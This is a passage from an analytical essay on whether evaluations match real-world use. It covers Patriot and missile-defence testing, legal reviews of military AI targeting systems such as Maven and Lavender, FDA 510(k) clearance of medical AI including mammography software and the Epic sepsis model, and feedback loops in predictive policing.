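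The critics had better evidence than the 9 per cent. Theodore Postol and George Lewis, two researchers at MIT, studied television footage that covered 27 to 29 of the engagements. Video cameras take 30 frames a second, and a fast Scud moves about 70 metres between frames. In the first frame that showed a Patriot exploding, they measured the distance from the Scud to the centre of the fireball. They then divided it by d, the distance the Scud appeared to move from one frame to the next, and called the result N. The explosion could have happened up to one frame earlier, so the Patriot had missed by at least

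$$d \times |N - 1|$$

They called an attempt a clear miss only if N was 3 or more. For a Scud low in the atmosphere, filmed from the side, d is about 33 metres, so a clear miss means the Patriot missed by at least 66 metres. A Patriot had to explode within 5 to 10 metres of a Scud to destroy it. Postol told Congress that Patriots missed by hundreds of metres or more in all but two to four of roughly 25 attempts.

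The physicist Peter Zimmerman objected that video always shows the explosion too late, behind the Scud, so a clean hit looks like a miss. Subtracting one frame's movement deals with that objection. The American Physical Society asked Sullivan and colleagues to examine the dispute, and they found the technical challenges to the video analysis "largely wanting". Israeli officials, working from their own studies, credited the Patriot with destroying at most one or two warheads over Israel. Together, these findings make a low success rate much more likely than the Army's 59 per cent. But, as GAO concluded, the Army had not collected the data needed for a precise figure.

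Collins and Pinch add that the same result can look good or bad depending on the question. Washington badly wanted to keep Israel out of the war, and Israel stayed out. The Patriot may have helped by reassuring Israelis that somebody was defending them. A convincing explosion in the sky could be enough for that purpose, but it is no reason to rely on a Patriot battery to protect troops.

### From the Patriot to a national defence

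The Patriot's reputation went beyond even the wartime claims. Spinardi reports that its supposed success persuaded members of both parties in Congress to support "hit-to-kill" defence against intercontinental missiles, in which an interceptor destroys a warhead by colliding with it. This had little in common with what the Patriot did, since a Patriot explodes near its target and intercontinental warheads arrive at about 7 km per second, more than three times as fast as a Scud.

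The programme's own tests were also unlike an attack. The target carried a satellite-navigation transmitter or a radar beacon, because no suitable radar could follow the first part of its flight. The defenders knew when and from where the target was coming. Its decoys included a large balloon that looked nothing like the warhead to an infrared sensor. The interceptors hit the target in one of three attempts between October 1999 and July 2000, and President Clinton put off deciding whether to deploy the system.

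Most of these artificial conditions had good reasons. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's test director, told Congress that early tests were designed to teach the engineers as much as possible and were never meant to support full deployment. Some limits came from range safety and the need to keep debris away from satellites. A single flight test cost around $100 million (Spinardi, 2009, *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence*), so nobody could try every scenario.

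President George W. Bush ordered deployment in 2002. Supporters argued that some defence was better than none, and that the military would learn by operating the system. The first argument is reasonable if the alternative is no defence at all. But authorising deployment, which was supposed to produce better evidence, made people more reluctant to collect it. Spinardi finds that after deployment and several failures the tests became less demanding. Because the tests had to persuade Congress and the public as well as inform engineers, a failure that would have taught the engineers something had become politically damaging.

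### What a legal review asks

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires legal reviews of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, from the first studies through to adoption. States that have joined the protocol must determine whether the law would prohibit their use "in some or all circumstances". Accuracy matters because the law forbids weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military target. The United States and Israel have not joined, although the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own rules.

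Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its commentary on the protocol, explains that a state does not have to foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. This keeps reviews manageable, but it also gives a good deal of power to whoever describes the expected use. A program that recognises tanks in desert daylight may pass a review for those conditions. If a brigade then uses it in a snowbound town, the review does not cover that use, although the certificate is unchanged. Commanders remain responsible for the legality of each attack, but they may assume that the reviewers have dealt with the software.

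In the United States, Directive 3000.09 adds rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The 2012 version, described in Firlej and Taeihagh's *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), requires developers to verify and validate hardware and software rigorously and to put the system through realistic developmental and operational tests. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." After a change to the system, testers rerun earlier tests to check that safety features still work, and they test any new operating state. The Pentagon kept this general approach when it revised the directive in 2023.

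Rerunning old tests can show that an update has broken nothing the tests cover, but not that the tests still resemble the use. This problem is worse for software that learns or keeps a memory. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, such as that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current. AI agents weaken all eight assumptions. An agent that remembers last week's work is a slightly different system this week, even without an update. Agents can also choose their own sources and tools, so the system in the field may include parts that were not in the test.

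Richard and colleagues think testing can still support narrower claims, for instance that an agent stays within set limits on a particular kind of mission, or that its results vary by a known amount from run to run. They also want evidence to have an expiry condition and a named owner. That would suit Article 36 quite well, because somebody would have to repeat the similarity judgement when a review expired.

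Decision aids are harder to bring under review. Software that only recommends targets does not select and attack them by itself, so it falls outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. Whether it counts as a means or method of warfare under Article 36 is debatable. The lawyer Klaudia Klonowska has argued that states should review such systems when they shape decisions about attacks. That seems right, at least where people barely check the recommendations. The US government has said that an operator who reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force."

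### Targeting software outside its test

In an Air Force experiment, a target-recognition program performed much worse on data from a second sensor. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports that the program did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles at once. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was then right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, though it was 90 per cent confident.

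The 90 per cent was the program's estimate of its own reliability, not a measured success rate. The test also changed the angle and the number of missiles together, so the result can't show which caused the drop. Military Times describes the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", but it came from a second set of test data, and accuracy in battle might be higher or lower.

Published figures for Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, also vary with conditions. Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video, and Palantir now supplies its main software. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in snow. An average therefore depends on how much of the testing was done in snow, and it would overstate Maven's accuracy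 for a unit in northern Norway and understate it for a unit in Kuwait.

The Army had a sensible reason to use software that was worse than its own soldiers. One targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, up from 30 without it. If a person checks each suggestion properly, a mediocre detector can still save a lot of searching. But 80 an hour leaves 45 seconds for each target, so the claim that people will catch the software's mistakes needs to be tested at that speed.

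### Lavender and the 90 per cent

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Guardian published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender. By their account, it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it listed about 37,000 people. Early in the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it had correctly identified 90 per cent as affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved its sweeping use. Officers told +972 that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

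A random sample of marked people is a proper way to estimate one measure, positive predictive value, which is the share of the system's alerts that are correct. If the staff checked 400 people, the usual margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. If the 10 percent error rate held for a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people would be on it by mistake, with a range of about 2,600 to 4,800.

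The sample contained only people Lavender had marked, so it could not show how many militants the system missed. That matters for the army's own purposes, because a list can be 90 per cent correct and still leave out most militants. The estimate also depends on how the checkers decided who was affiliated. If they consulted the same phone records and surveillance that Lavender had used, they would tend to repeat its mistakes.

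The accuracy rate applies only to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample. Officers told +972 that the threshold moved, and that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police and civil defence workers. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first list has 20,000 names and 90 per cent are correct. The army then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people with weaker scores, of whom 60 per cent are correct. The longer list is about 76 per cent correct, rather than 90, and the number of people on it by mistake has risen from 2,000 to 8,800.

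Even a perfect score for identifying affiliation would not settle whether a person is a lawful target. Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The Red Cross holds that members of an armed group become targets by having a continuous fighting role, while some governments take a broader view of membership. Under either view, a police officer or clerk is not a lawful target merely because Hamas runs the ministry. The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians nearby, which depends on the building and the time of day. The 90 per cent figure does not measure who is inside. According to +972, the army often struck men at home, using other software to track when they arrived, and sometimes hit a house when the man was elsewhere.

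The Israeli military disputes the account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who might be one, and that analysts must examine each target independently. If so, the 90 per cent figure describes the raw material given to analysts, and the result that matters is how often the analysts were right. If the officers' account is accurate, the independent examination was often a formality. The analysts' work is decisive in both accounts, but neither includes a measurement of it.

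One officer told the Guardian that everyone in the unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is Meehl's case for formulas with lives at stake, and a grieving soldier may choose worse than a program. But checking a sample of files is a much weaker test than checking against real outcomes, as Meehl's studies did.

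### The school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal. The military missed a note identifying the building as a school, and its target information was stored in ageing databases. US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war. The Journal warned that the Pentagon had underfunded human review of lethal decisions.

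Newsweek reported in November 2026 that officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by then. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The published details are compatible with Palantir's reply. If a database still lists a building as a military site after a school has moved in, a program can recognise the building perfectly and still get its use wrong. An accuracy figure for tanks would not have revealed this problem. Finding it would have required a test of the whole process, including the age of the records and the time reviewers had for each target. Speed makes such errors harder to catch. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes an Air Force goal of 1,000 targets an hour, which would give each of 50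 reviewers three minutes per target. Some targeting experts hope that more automation would help, for example by checking targets against public maps and flagging any mismatch for a person. That sounds plausible for an error like this one, and fairly easy to test on past target lists.

### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's office for operational testing from 94 staff to about 45 and ended its contractor support. Congress had created the office in 1983 to get a view of weapons tests that was independent of the people buying the weapons. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work there, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but the cuts leave fewer people to check whether those tests are realistic.

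Their workload is unlikely to shrink. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues note that the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in its announcement. In 2000 Philip Coyle, who was then running the testing office, told Congress that an interceptor could easily tell the warhead from the balloon.

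## Approval by likeness to an earlier device

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually decide whether a new medical device is like one already on sale. If it is, the maker can often sell it without a trial on patients. Nearly all medical AI in the United States reached the market this way. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, puts the number of approved AI devices at more than 1,600 by September 2026. Innolitics, a consultancy, reports in *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) that 84 of the 86 AI devices authorised that quarter took this route.

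### How the comparison works

The route is called 510(k), after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* describes roughly these steps:

1. The maker states the intended use, such as helping radiologists find lung nodules on chest X-rays.
2. The maker names a predicate, an already marketed device to compare it with. This is often a recent one, but it can be a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976, when the current system began.
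3. Reviewers check that the two devices have the same intended use.
4. Reviewers compare the technology. They accept differences that do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
5. Where the technology differs, reviewers use performance data to decide whether the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The data may come from patients, but laboratory measurements and software checks can be enough.
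6. The FDA sends a letter clearing the device, usually within 90 days, and the public can read a summary of the evidence.

The FDA can clear a new device by finding it "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called its predicate. The agency advises makers to check that their tests are relevant to the device's intended use, but this use is described in general terms that cover every hospital that might buy the device.

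A maker whose device fails the comparison can resubmit it with new data or try another route. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, tallied the routes that 691 AI devices had taken to market by July 2023.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already on the market | The new device is as safe and effective as the predicate | 668 (96.7 per cent) |
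| De Novo | The risk is low or moderate and no predicate exists | The device is itself safe and effective for its intended use | 20 |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | Clinical evidence shows that the device is itself safe and effective | 3 |

In its training material, the FDA warns makers not to call a cleared device "FDA approved", because the term applies only to devices with premarket approval. Even researchers ignore the distinction. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in its title, but only two of the 903 devices it examined had premarket approval. The wrong word matters a little, since it can make a finding that a device is similar to an earlier one sound like a finding that it benefits patients.

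### A chain of small steps

In an invented example, three companies make programs that mark possible wrist fractures on X-rays for a doctor to check. Each company after the first names the previous company's program as its predicate.

| Program | What is new | Evidence | Fractures marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fixed rules for spotting a break in the edge of a bone | Trial with 2,000 adults in emergency departments, with follow-up | 93 per cent |
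| Second | A neural network replaces the rules | 400 stored X-rays of adults | 90 per cent |
| Third | The network also reads X-rays of teenagers and images from portable machines | 300 stored X-rays | 87 per cent |

Suppose reviewers accept a program whose sensitivity is at most three percentage points below its predicate's. Write s₀ for the first program's sensitivity, δ for the loss that reviewers tolerate, and k for the number of comparisons since. The only guarantee is then

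$$s_k \geq s_0 - k\delta$$

Two comparisons together allow sensitivity to fall by six points, although no reviewer accepted a loss of more than three. Statisticians worry about the same drift in drug trials and call it biocreep. The six-point figure is also too optimistic, because it assumes that all three companies measured sensitivity on the same kind of X-ray. A program that finds 87 per cent of fractures in one company's stored images might find 75 per cent in another's. The original trial also followed patients to see whether they got the right treatment, but nobody has checked this for the third program, which uses a different method on different patients and different machines.

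Lin and colleagues cite a finding that about a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) have chains of predicates that go back to devices without any AI. Windecker and colleagues add that the rules let a maker use a predicate that the predicate's manufacturer has voluntarily recalled. Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026) describes a short chain, in which the predicate for a dental AI program had itself gone through De Novo review, so only one comparison separated the program from a device that reviewers had judged on its own evidence.

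Reviewers can also stop a chain at any link, and they would probably ask our third company for data on teenagers, whose bones are still growing. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports the FDA's account of one type of image-reading software. Over several years the agency put every application on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. This is good evidence that reviewers read the data. It doesn't tell us how far the devices they eventually cleared had moved from anything tested on patients. (AI companies face a similar question when they rely on an earlier model's safety tests to release a new one.)

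### What the public record contains

Lin and colleagues read the public summaries for their 691 devices. They found a study design in 368 of them (53.3 per cent), and six of these were randomised trials. Their abstract reports the six as 1.6 per cent, which is their share of the 368; they are 0.9 per cent of all the devices. Among the summaries that gave the number of participants, the median was 300. Only 24 per cent of summaries gave a sensitivity.

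A device with no reported study design may still have been studied, because a full application can run to hundreds of pages that reviewers see but the public does not. Some AI devices also don't need a sensitivity figure, because they sharpen scans or plan operations rather than detect illness. The survey is better evidence of what a hospital can find out before buying than of what the FDA knew.

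Windecker and colleagues reviewed the summaries of 903 devices, up to August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there had been none for 218, and did not say either way for 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing data, 41 followed new patients without randomising them, 12 were randomised, and 259 had no stated design. By the makers' own account, about a quarter of the devices reached the market without a clinical study.

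The share of orthopaedic AI devices with no clinical testing fell from 62 per cent in 2017–2019 to under 20 per cent in 2022–2024, according to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (Lee, Jay and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorted 70 devices by the testing their makers reported. About 23 per cent had only been bench-tested, 69 per cent had been tested retrospectively on existing patient data, and 9 per cent had been tested prospectively on patients recruited for the purpose. None of the 70 had been recalled.

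The most quoted count, which is also the least favourable, comes from *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). They covered every AI device authorised up to 5 December 2025 and linked 34 of them to a registered trial. In three of those trials, the main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. They did not count trials of accuracy, however large.

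The title claims more than the method can support. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the registrations mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Their search turned up 30 prospective trials among 1,357 devices, whereas Windecker and colleagues had already found 53 prospective or randomised studies among 903. A trial that started after clearance would be especially easy to miss, because the maker would already have written the summary. The true number is therefore probably higher than three, though it would have to be much higher to change the overall finding. A trial of survival would also make no sense for many of these devices, such as a program that measures the angle of a knee.

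Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records and found that makers had recalled 60 of them. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices whose summaries reported no validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020.

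The analysis behind the figure of 2.8 did not allow for whether a device included hardware or was only software, which could explain a good part of the result. In Windecker and colleagues' data, makers had recalled 29 of 239 devices that included hardware (12 per cent), but only 14 of 664 pure software products (2 per cent). The recalls that Lin and colleagues list include a cracked probe handle and a lubricating grease that showed up on head scans, neither of which more clinical testing of the AI would have prevented. A scanner with an AI feature may be more likely both to need a recall and to be approved on bench tests alone. The link between limited testing and recalls is plausible, but I would not put much weight on the figure of 2.8.

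### Computer-aided mammography

A stricter approval route does not guarantee a better match between test and use. In 1998 the FDA gave premarket approval to R2 Technology's ImageChecker, a program that marked suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist would look again. The evidence came from old films and from tests with radiologists. For *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (2000), Warren Burhenne and colleagues collected earlier mammograms of 427 women whose cancers were found at a later screening. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of these mammograms already showed enough to call the woman back. The program marked the cancer on 89 of the 115, or 77 per cent.

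The program can help catch a cancer only if the radiologist acts on its mark. A hospital could easily miss this and conclude that the program would catch three-quarters of the cancers its radiologists overlooked. Suppose the program leaves two false marks on each woman's films, and five women in 1,000 have cancer. The radiologist then sees about 400 false marks for every woman with cancer, and has good reason to start dismissing the program's marks.

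Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying extra for computer-aided readings in the early 2000s. By 2008 radiologists were using such software for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) compared 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted the software, using records of about 429,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002. At the clinics that adopted it, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, but chance could explain the rise.

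Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared about 496,000 readings with the software and 130,000 without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with the software and 87.3 per cent without, and specificity was almost identical. Among radiologists who had worked both ways, sensitivity was significantly lower with the software, perhaps because they relaxed when they saw no mark. The mammograms were digital and dated from 2003 to 2009, which largely answers the objections that the clinics in the earlier study used film and were still learning to use the software. Neither study randomised anyone, so the clinics or patients may have differed in other ways, but a large benefit would probably have shown up in the results.

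Ridley reports in *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* that in January 2020 the FDA moved software for detecting breast cancer on mammograms into the moderate-risk class, which opened the easier 510(k) route to new products. The new rules also require makers to show that the software improves radiologists' performance, not just that it marks cancers, so the change is less odd than it looks after Lehman's results. This is a better test than the one with the 115 films, but radiologists still usually take it in a reading room with stored images, knowing that many of the women have cancer and that no patient is waiting.

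### The Epic sepsis model

Some software reaches patients without any comparison to an earlier device. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, developed a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient records from three health systems and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

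In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

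The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. A different threshold would reduce missed cases but add false alerts, or the reverse, but it could not raise the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Much of the gap seems to come from how each side defined success. Epic had defined sepsis partly by billing codes and by when doctors intervened. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria and counted only scores from before the sepsis began. When they also counted scores from the three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. A model can do well on that measure by detecting signs that doctors have already started treatment, but such a late prediction doesn't help them.

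Abulibdeh and colleagues use the Epic model to illustrate the risks of thinly tested FDA devices, but the FDA had never cleared it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if health professionals can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Doctors probably could not do this with a proprietary score. The model came as a feature of record software that hospitals already had, and each hospital decided whether to switch it on.

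Epic and the FDA both later changed their approach. In 2022 Epic revised the model to rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders as a warning sign, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The same year the FDA said in guidance that software that warns of sepsis is a medical device, and in 2024 it authorised a sepsis program from the company Prenosis through De Novo review. Around the turn of 2026 the agency loosened its policy on other decision-support software. A program that gives a single recommendation used to count as a device, but can now be sold without review if it meets the agency's remaining criteria, according to a press report quoted on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2025).

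### A trial that resembled the use

Mammography also provides one of the best examples of a test that matches its use. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women who came for routine screening to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest.

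The trial tested people and software together, with the patients, radiologists and clinics of an ordinary screening programme. The researchers also waited to see which women developed cancer after a clear result and before their next screening, known as interval cancer.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5 per cent | 73.8 per cent |
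| Specificity | 98.5 per cent | 98.5 per cent |

The clinics found more cancers with no more false alarms, and interim results had shown that they needed 44 per cent fewer readings. This is close to the best evidence that a Swedish clinic with the same software and machines could have.

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It was higher in the AI group mainly because screening found 76 more cancers. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the extra cancers found would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would have required many more women and years.

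The trial also left several uses untested. American clinics normally have one radiologist per mammogram, so they have no second reading to save, and a trial against two readers cannot show what the software would add to one. The Swedish clinics used one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The trial did not test rival programs, or the program working alone, which a health service short of radiologists may want next. A competitor could name Transpara as its predicate and win clearance with a study of stored images, and its salespeople could then mention the Swedish trial to hospitals. The competitor would have broken no 510(k) rule, but the hospital would be buying a program cleared for its likeness to the one in the trial.

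### The regulator's case for comparison

Comparing a new device with a known one helps reviewers decide what to test. If earlier fracture programs tended to miss hairline cracks, reviewers can ask that the test include them. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends the method as right for most medical devices, and notes that about 98 per cent of those needing review before sale go through it. Requiring a new trial for each would be slow and often pointless. This argument works well for a slightly better thermometer, but it is weaker when a neural network replaces fixed rules, because the network may learn a shortcut, like the chest tubes in the lung images, that its predicate could not have learned.

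Patients' access to devices is another reason for approval by likeness. When the FDA accepts a new type of device through De Novo review, that device can serve as a predicate, and later makers can use the cheaper 510(k) route. PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* summarises an order in which the agency expected lighter rules to improve access. The supply of predicates keeps growing. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists new classifications that autumn for AI that reads cervical smear slides and for software that refers patients with signs of fibrotic lung disease.

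Abulibdeh and colleagues want prospective studies with at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and trials with at least 2,000 afterwards. They concede that a program may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in 2021, and its final results appeared in 2026. Still, a program can go on sale while the larger trial runs, so their proposal would delay access less than requiring all the evidence first.

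The FDA also relies on monitoring after sale. Makers must report serious problems, and the agency can act on them. Lin and colleagues surveyed 691 devices and found 489 reports involving 36 of them, with 30 injuries and one death. So few reports could mean that the devices are safe, or that nobody notices when a program misses a tumour, since the patient goes home.

The FDA made much the same point when a company asked it to rely more on monitoring. In October 2025 a petition on behalf of the Australian firm Harrison.ai asked for a partial exemption from 510(k) for four types of radiology software. A maker that already had clearance for one device of a relevant type could have sold new devices of that type without review if it monitored them after sale and met other conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency received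 more than 45 comments. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected in its comment that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones.

The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, it rejected the claim that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong. A doctor looking at a screening mammogram often cannot tell a true alert from a false one without a biopsy. The agency also wrote that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" even in the processes behind the cleared device. 康 (2026) reports in *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* that a final order in September confirmed the refusal.

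The refusal is sound, but it weakens the agency's defence. If doctors cannot see the errors, monitoring after sale cannot make up for limited evidence before sale, whether or not the device went through 510(k). The FDA seems to know this. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, which suggests it did not yet have a settled method.

Makers keep changing devices that the FDA has already cleared. Of the 84 clearances that Innolitics counted in the spring of 2026, 12 were Special 510(k)s, a quicker review for changes to a maker's own device. Some of the 12 changed which patients the device was for. In the orthopaedic survey, four of the seven devices that went through this quicker review had no reported clinical testing. Twelve of the spring's 86 authorisations mentioned a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes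 future changes and how it will test them, so that it can make them without a new application.

General-purpose models will make intended use harder to compare. In September, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reported the 510(k) clearance of a program built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The clearance covers one task, finding and locating suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, for which a predicate is easy to find. A program that writes the whole report, or answers whatever a doctor asks about the image, would have no obvious predicate and no single task to test. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for advice on how to assess their risks, what to require before sale and how to monitor them afterwards.

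## Predictive policing scored against police records

Police who buy a program that forecasts crime score it against their own records. They have no check comparable to a biopsy, which can usually settle whether a mammography program was right about a suspicious spot. Police records include a crime only if somebody reports it or an officer finds it. Victims in the United States reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police in 2022, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Officers find crimes mostly where their commanders send them, so a forecast that decides where they go also affects which crimes enter the records later used to score it.

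### How a forecast can make itself look right

Suppose a town has two districts, North and South. Each month it divides its patrols in proportion to the crimes recorded in each district the month before. A patrol finds a crime on 10 per cent of its visits to North and 11 per cent of its visits to South, and nobody else reports anything. If s is the share of patrols that go to South, the next month's share follows from

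$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1 - s_{t+1}} = \frac{0.11}{0.10} \times \frac{s_t}{1 - s_t}$$

The town starts with an even split.

| Month | Patrols sent to South | Recorded crime in South | True share of crime in South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 52 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 2 | 52 per cent | 55 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 10 | 70 per cent | 72 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 25 | 91 per cent | 92 per cent | 52 per cent |

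By month 25 the program forecasts that 91 per cent of crime will happen in South, and 92 per cent of recorded crime is there. The forecast looks almost perfect when scored against the records, but it overstates South's actual share of crime by 38 percentage points.

The two crime rates come from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017). In their model the town keeps all its old records, so the drift is slower, but they prove that the district with slightly more crime still ends up with all the patrols. If the two districts have equal crime, the final split depends on chance and on the records the town started with.

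Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby. If residents' reports count for half of the data and follow the true crime rates, the equation that Ensign and colleagues derive gives a figure of 53.6 per cent of patrols for South, slightly more than the correct 52.4 per cent. The error grows as the districts' crime rates differ more, which is also when a forecast would be most useful.

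Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data without changing the program. If police spend 90 per cent of their time in one district and 10 per cent in the other, the correction discards 90 per cent of the crimes they find in the first and 10 per cent of those they find in the second. In simulations, this brought the forecasts back to roughly the right split between the districts, with a good deal of noise. The correction depends on reported and discovered crimes following the true crime rates, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't.

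The loop should be strongest for drug crime, since drug users seldom report themselves. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) ran drug-crime records from Oakland, California, through the published algorithm of PredPol, then the best-known forecasting program. They compared its forecasts for 2011 with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. According to the American Mathematical Society, a few neighbourhoods with more non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, and PredPol's algorithm sent police back to such neighbourhoods. In data Ensign and colleagues took from this study, the district with the most recorded incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen one had seven, although estimated drug use differed by a factor of only 1.6.

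PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports the reply. It is a fair one, since Lum and Isaac showed what the algorithm would do with data that the company said it left out. A stolen car usually enters the records because its owner calls the police, so the feedback loop should be much weaker for car theft. But it may not disappear, and robbery and assault, which PredPol also forecast in some cities, go unreported far more often.

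### The PredPol field trial

PredPol's method borrows from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. It divides a city into squares and gives each square n a crime rate at time t:

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta \omega e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

The first term is the square's long-run rate. The second adds a little for each past crime there, and the addition fades with time.

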